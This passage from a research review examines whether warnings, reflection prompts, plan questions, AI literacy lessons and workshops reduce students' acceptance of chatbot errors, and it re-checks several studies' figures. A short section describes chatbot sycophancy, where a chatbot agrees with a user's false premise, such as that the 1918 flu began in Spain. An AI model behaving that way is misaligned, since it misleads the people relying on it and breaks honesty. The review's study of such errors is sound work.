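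The share of errors that students remove also depends on the type of error. If students recognised 90% of the invented references they checked but only 10% of the misleading omissions, and the other numbers stayed the same, they would remove 24% of the invented references and 3% of the omissions. Most of the errors left in their essays would then be of a kind that markers also find hard to see.

Checking can also remove true statements. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that students check 30% of the claims and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones they check. They would correct about 16 errors and lose about 14 true statements. An essay can usually lose a few true statements without much harm, so the checking may still be worthwhile, but the trade-off gets worse as chatbots become more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, students who checked in the same way would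 correct one or two errors and remove about 15 true statements.

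## Warnings, reflection prompts and lessons

People can adopt fewer of a chatbot's errors by getting better at recognising them, or by accepting less of everything it writes. Anyone testing a way to reduce overreliance therefore has to measure both how many wrong answers people still accept and how many correct ones they start to reject.

Suppose students accept 90% of a chatbot's true statements and 60% of its false ones. One lesson lowers these figures to 88% and 40%, and another lowers them to 70% and 40%. If an answer contains nine true statements and one false one, either lesson reduces the number of false statements students accept by only 0.2 on average. The first lesson also reduces the number of true statements they accept by about 0.2, and the second reduces it by 1.8. Researchers who counted only accepted errors would rate the two lessons equally.

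Researchers have tried reminding people that chatbots make mistakes, making them stop and think before accepting an answer, and teaching them how chatbots work. Few of the studies measured both outcomes well.

### Reminding people that chatbots make mistakes

OpenAI shows ChatGPT users the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The essay experiment, *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info*, took its title from this warning but did not test it.

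At the Norwegian School of Economics, Hoem and Ervik (2025), in *A new future of information retrieval?*, compared people's trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia in a large survey experiment. Telling people about ChatGPT's own warning that it can give incorrect information had no measurable effect on their trust. Hoem and Ervik call this surprising, but a warning can hardly change the minds of people who already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes. All 15 of the London medical students whom Alazzawi and Lam interviewed, for example, had seen it get things wrong. Hoem and Ervik's summary gives neither the sample size nor the margin of error, so a small effect remains possible.

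A warning could still make people more careful without changing how they rate a chatbot. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A random half also saw ChatGPT's warning displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

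The title overstates these results. The 95% range for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could plausibly have lowered the share of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The share also had little room to fall, because students rarely followed ChatGPT in the first place. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already about as low as it could get.

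They support this with a measure called the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The measure is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research. The comparison is loose because someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards an adviser's figure, while a student choosing between two diagnoses can only keep or change their answer.

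A bigger limitation is that the advice was not wrong. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student could reasonably keep the first choice or change it. The experiment shows whether a warning makes students discount ChatGPT's advice in general, but not whether it helps them reject errors or leads them to reject correct answers. One hint of a benefit was that, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

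Other research also suggests that general warnings have little effect. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a cue about verification made almost no difference unless people could use it to check something. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements. Urban and colleagues' Inconsistent students already doubted AI while trusting its output, even though they had received no warning.

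More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it in three kinds of task. For example, a warning that chatbots often repeat popular myths about how things got their names would point a student straight to the claim about Spain. But writing such a warning requires knowing a chatbot's weak points, which change with each new model.

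Most of the studies in the review measured only whether people relied on the AI, so when a warning has no effect, it is hard to know why. People may not have become sceptical, they may have been sceptical but not checked, or they may have checked and missed the error. A clearer warning would help only with the first problem.

### Three questions before the final answer

A warning that students see every day is easy to stop noticing. Ren's experiment, in which undergraduates answered 24 multiple-choice questions with or without GPT-5.4, tested a more demanding reminder. One group of 114 students consulted the chatbot and then gave their final answers. Another group of 114 did the same, but first had to respond to three questions:

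- "What is my own reason for the answer before relying on AI?"
- "Which part of the AI explanation is supported by evidence rather than fluency?"
- "What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?"

Students who answered these questions accepted 39.7% of the chatbot's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for those who did not. Each student received about eight wrong recommendations, so the prompts reduced the number they accepted from about five to about three.

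These percentages include cases where a student had already chosen the same wrong answer before consulting the chatbot, so the chatbot persuaded students less than 62.4% of the time. Including these cases should not distort the comparison much, because Ren assigned students to the groups at random.

### Checking Ren's figures

The accuracy Ren reports for the reflection group doesn't match the paper's other figures either. The table's highest possible accuracy assumes that students found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice.

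| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final answer matched the chatbot's (reported reliance) | 59% | 47% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 51% | 54% |
| Reported accuracy | 72.4% | 75.1% |

Ren does not mention the mismatch. The paper separately reports that students revised their answers towards the chatbot's advice on 58.6% of trials without reflection and 46.8% with it, which round to the 59% and 47% reported for reliance. The two measures should differ, because reliance also includes questions on which the student agreed with the chatbot from the start. Ren may therefore have put the revision rates in the row for reliance by mistake.

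If so, true reliance was higher, and the contradiction could disappear. To reach the reported accuracy, students without the prompts must have matched the chatbot on at least 81% of all questions, and those with the prompts on at least 68%.

The main result doesn't depend on the reliance figures, and other numbers in the paper support it. The chatbot gave one group 922 wrong recommendations and the other 902, which add up to the 1,824 observations in Ren's analysis. The reported odds ratio of 0.40 also fits the drop from 62.4% to 39.7%. It is reasonable to think the prompts helped, but the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain until someone checks the raw data, which Ren has offered to share.

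### Did reflection make students reject good advice?

Ren writes that both groups frequently accepted correct advice but gives no percentages. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If students who rejected a wrong recommendation then chose the right answer 66% of the time, as students working alone did, the reported accuracy implies that students accepted about 97% of correct recommendations without the prompts and 93% with them. If that 66% were instead anywhere from 50% to 100%, acceptance of correct advice would be about two to eight percentage points lower with the prompts.

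The prompts therefore seem to have improved students' judgement more than they increased general suspicion. But overall accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with the prompts, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Students adopted fewer wrong answers, but they sometimes replaced them with other wrong answers and probably also rejected a few right ones.

It is also unclear which part of the prompts helped. Students who answered them spent 18 seconds longer on each question, so the delay itself may have helped. The third prompt also implies that rejecting the chatbot is sometimes right. A comparison group that answered three unrelated questions would have shown whether the content mattered.

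Ren told students not to search the web and turned off the chatbot's browsing, so they improved without checking other sources. They could do this because they could often work out the answers from the logic of a problem or the data in a graph. A student can't work out where the 1918 flu began this way, and the first prompt might even do harm, since the name "Spanish flu" could easily become the student's "own reason" for believing the claim. The second prompt is more useful here because it might make the student notice that the chatbot has offered no evidence, though they would still have to look for some.

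Students in the experiment had to answer the prompts before they could continue, but at home they could skip them. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, only half of the people given an optional checking button used it.

### Questioning a plan for a piece of writing

Essays differ from multiple-choice questions because a chatbot can make many decisions before it writes the first sentence. Some AI systems therefore show users a plan before drafting. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice mistakes. In July and August 2025, they recruited 214 adults, not specifically students, in the UK and the US through Prolific.

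All participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as a persuasive essay and a summary of a news article. The researchers had prepared the plans and drafts with GPT-4o and planted an error in three of the plans, and these errors carried over into the drafts. For each task, participants read the plan and draft, answered any questions their group received, and then wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted flawed work as overreliance.

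There were four groups:

- One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- Another named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third answered both kinds of question.
- A fourth answered neither.

A plan for an essay on the 1918 pandemic might include a step describing how the disease spread from Spain to the rest of Europe. A student who had to identify the assumption behind this step might realise that it assumes the disease began in Spain. Asking what would happen if the step failed is less likely to reveal the problem.

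The results fit this reasoning to some extent. People who looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance and people who imagined a change to the plan had the highest, but this was the only statistically significant difference between any two groups. Ghosh and colleagues write that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, yet overreliance was not significantly lower with that question than with no question. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work, so there was no sign that the questions made people too suspicious.

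A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but in the adjusted model its odds of doing so were less than half those of the group with no question. People also did worse on tasks with planted errors in the raw results, but better on them in the adjusted model.

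Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally set up the model to predict inaccurate feedback. In that case, asking about assumptions would have helped, even compared with asking nothing. If the model is correct as published, asking about them did harm. So we can't tell from this experiment whether such questions are worth adding to a writing tool.

Participants' opinions did not match what worked. They rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, although the people who answered it missed the most errors.

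### A short lesson on how ChatGPT works

A lesson might give students a skill they can use anywhere, while prompts help only as long as someone keeps giving them. In Ren's experiment, students who rated their own AI literacy more highly accepted incorrect advice somewhat less often. This is a reason to try teaching AI literacy, but it doesn't prove that teaching works, because those students may have differed in other ways.

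In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text on 36 final-year high school students in Estonia in October 2024. All the students read a general introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half also read about how it predicts text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the others.

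The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or chose their own from a list.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Gap between accepting correct and wrong answers | 25 points | 14 points |

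The lesson made students reject significantly more correct answers. They also accepted fewer incorrect ones, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that students became more suspicious and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students who took longer to decide tended to reject more answers, both correct and incorrect.

The study included only 36 students, so the true effects could be quite different from its estimates. The 95% range for accepted errors runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, and the range for rejected correct answers runs from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. The title's claim that the lesson "does not reduce" overreliance is therefore too confident, because a substantial benefit is still possible.

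Some students may also have rejected ChatGPT's answer because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, not because they distrusted it. To discourage this, Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that followed, so a student who rejected a correct answer and then reached it independently could not select it. In ordinary schoolwork, that student would have spent a few extra minutes on the problem and perhaps learned something.

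Rejecting a wrong answer did not help much either. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%), little better than guessing among four options.

The text may have failed partly because it didn't get its main point across. Compared with students who had read only the introduction, those who read the text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One was a statement that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, the sort of specific warning that Blanchard and colleagues favour. The other was a five-minute text on AI literacy. The earlier studies generally used simulated AI advice, which may be less persuasive than a chatbot's written explanations.

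### Practising with a chatbot

Students may need practice as well as information. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and improving the prompt.

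Two days later, 116 students solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained all the necessary information. The other half left out something important and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

Students who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, while the other students used 66.7%. They also used slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the other students (27.9%). Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the prompt's quality, and their final answers were modestly better.

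This is more encouraging than the Estonian result, but it doesn't fully rule out general suspicion. The workshop lowered the use of poor prompts by 15 percentage points and of good prompts by 5, but the difference between the drops was not statistically significant. The researchers also assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. If less motivated students were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

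Clerc and colleagues did not teach students to check answers against outside sources, or test that approach. A student who asked a follow-up question about the claim that the Spanish flu began in Spain might just get a longer version of the same mistake.

The way students phrase their questions can also make mistakes more likely. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy, so a student who says that the flu started in Spain may get an answer that agrees. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to reduce the problem by teaching people to write better prompts. Their 60 participants ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after the training. Some were trained in prompting generally, and others were taught specifically about sycophancy.

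After the training, the assistant's advice repeated participants' incorrect rankings less often, but it still contained errors from earlier in the conversation. Better prompts can therefore improve what a chatbot writes, but people still need to check it. Everyone received some kind of training, so practice with the task may also account for part of the improvement.

### Longer courses

Over a semester, students have many more chances to see a chatbot fail. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) followed 42 undergraduates through a visual analytics course. The students used a small version of Qwen 2.5, a language model that can run on a laptop and makes more mistakes than the leading chatbots. The researchers chose it partly so that students would regularly see errors.

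The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of working. Some had to think through each task before consulting the model. Others could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output using course materials. The rest could use it however they liked. At the end of the course, students who thought first gave the model the lowest credibility score (5.65, after adjusting for their scores at the start), followed by those who had to evaluate its output (6.22) and those with no restrictions (6.60). Only the difference between thinking first and having no restrictions was statistically significant.

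Thinking first lowered credibility more than compulsory checking did, though with so few students the difference could be chance. If it is real, the reason may be that students who already have their own answer can compare the model's answer with it, while those who check the model's answer may often find that it is right.

The study measured how credible students found the model, not how many errors they adopted or how much correct output they rejected. Lower perceived credibility is an improvement only if students had trusted the model too much. Lessons from a weak model may also mislead students when they use a stronger one. One student, having seen a small model hallucinate, said, "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate." Bigger models usually make fewer such errors, so the student's reason for caution was partly mistaken.

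Even substantial training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. Physicians randomly assigned suggestions with serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

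The trial can't show whether the programme helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the errors still affected the physicians' reasoning, even though they had far more training than the Estonian or French students and had medical knowledge that could help them recognise a bad suggestion.

There is little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. The French students took their test two days after the workshop, and Islam and colleagues took their final measurements at the end of the course. Neither study tested students months later, when they might have forgotten the lesson or switched to a different chatbot.

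### Teaching aimed at epistemic beliefs

A lesson could also try to change what students count as a good reason to believe something. No published study seems to have changed students' epistemic beliefs and then measured their uptake of a chatbot's errors. The essay experiment did not try to change beliefs, and the Norwegian experiment with student teachers did not involve a chatbot.

One common way to change these beliefs is to show students studies with conflicting results, so that they stop expecting every question to have a simple answer. The risk, as Kerwer and Rosman point out, is that students may instead conclude that knowledge is just a matter of opinion. A student who reads several theories about where the 1918 flu began might decide that they are all equally plausible, including the theory that it began in Spain.

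Kerwer and Rosman therefore tested conflicts that students could resolve. For example, some studies seemed to show that schools discriminate against girls, and others that they discriminate against boys. The contradiction disappeared once students noticed that the studies covered different subjects, such as physics and languages. One group also wrote about how to reconcile the findings. Resolvable conflicts did not clearly change beliefs more than unresolvable ones, and the writing task made no clear difference either.

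The most useful change in belief may also differ from student to student. Zara, the Omani student, trusted ChatGPT because experts had made it. If a lesson taught her to doubt experts in general, she might also doubt the historians who could correct the claim about Spain. A student who relies mainly on intuition might instead need to learn to trust historians more.

Lessons on how chatbots work may already change some students' belief that ChatGPT is an authority. Puppart and Aru counted the wrong answers that students accepted after such a lesson but did not measure this belief. Asking a few questions about it before and after the lesson would show whether students who stopped seeing ChatGPT as an authority also accepted fewer errors.
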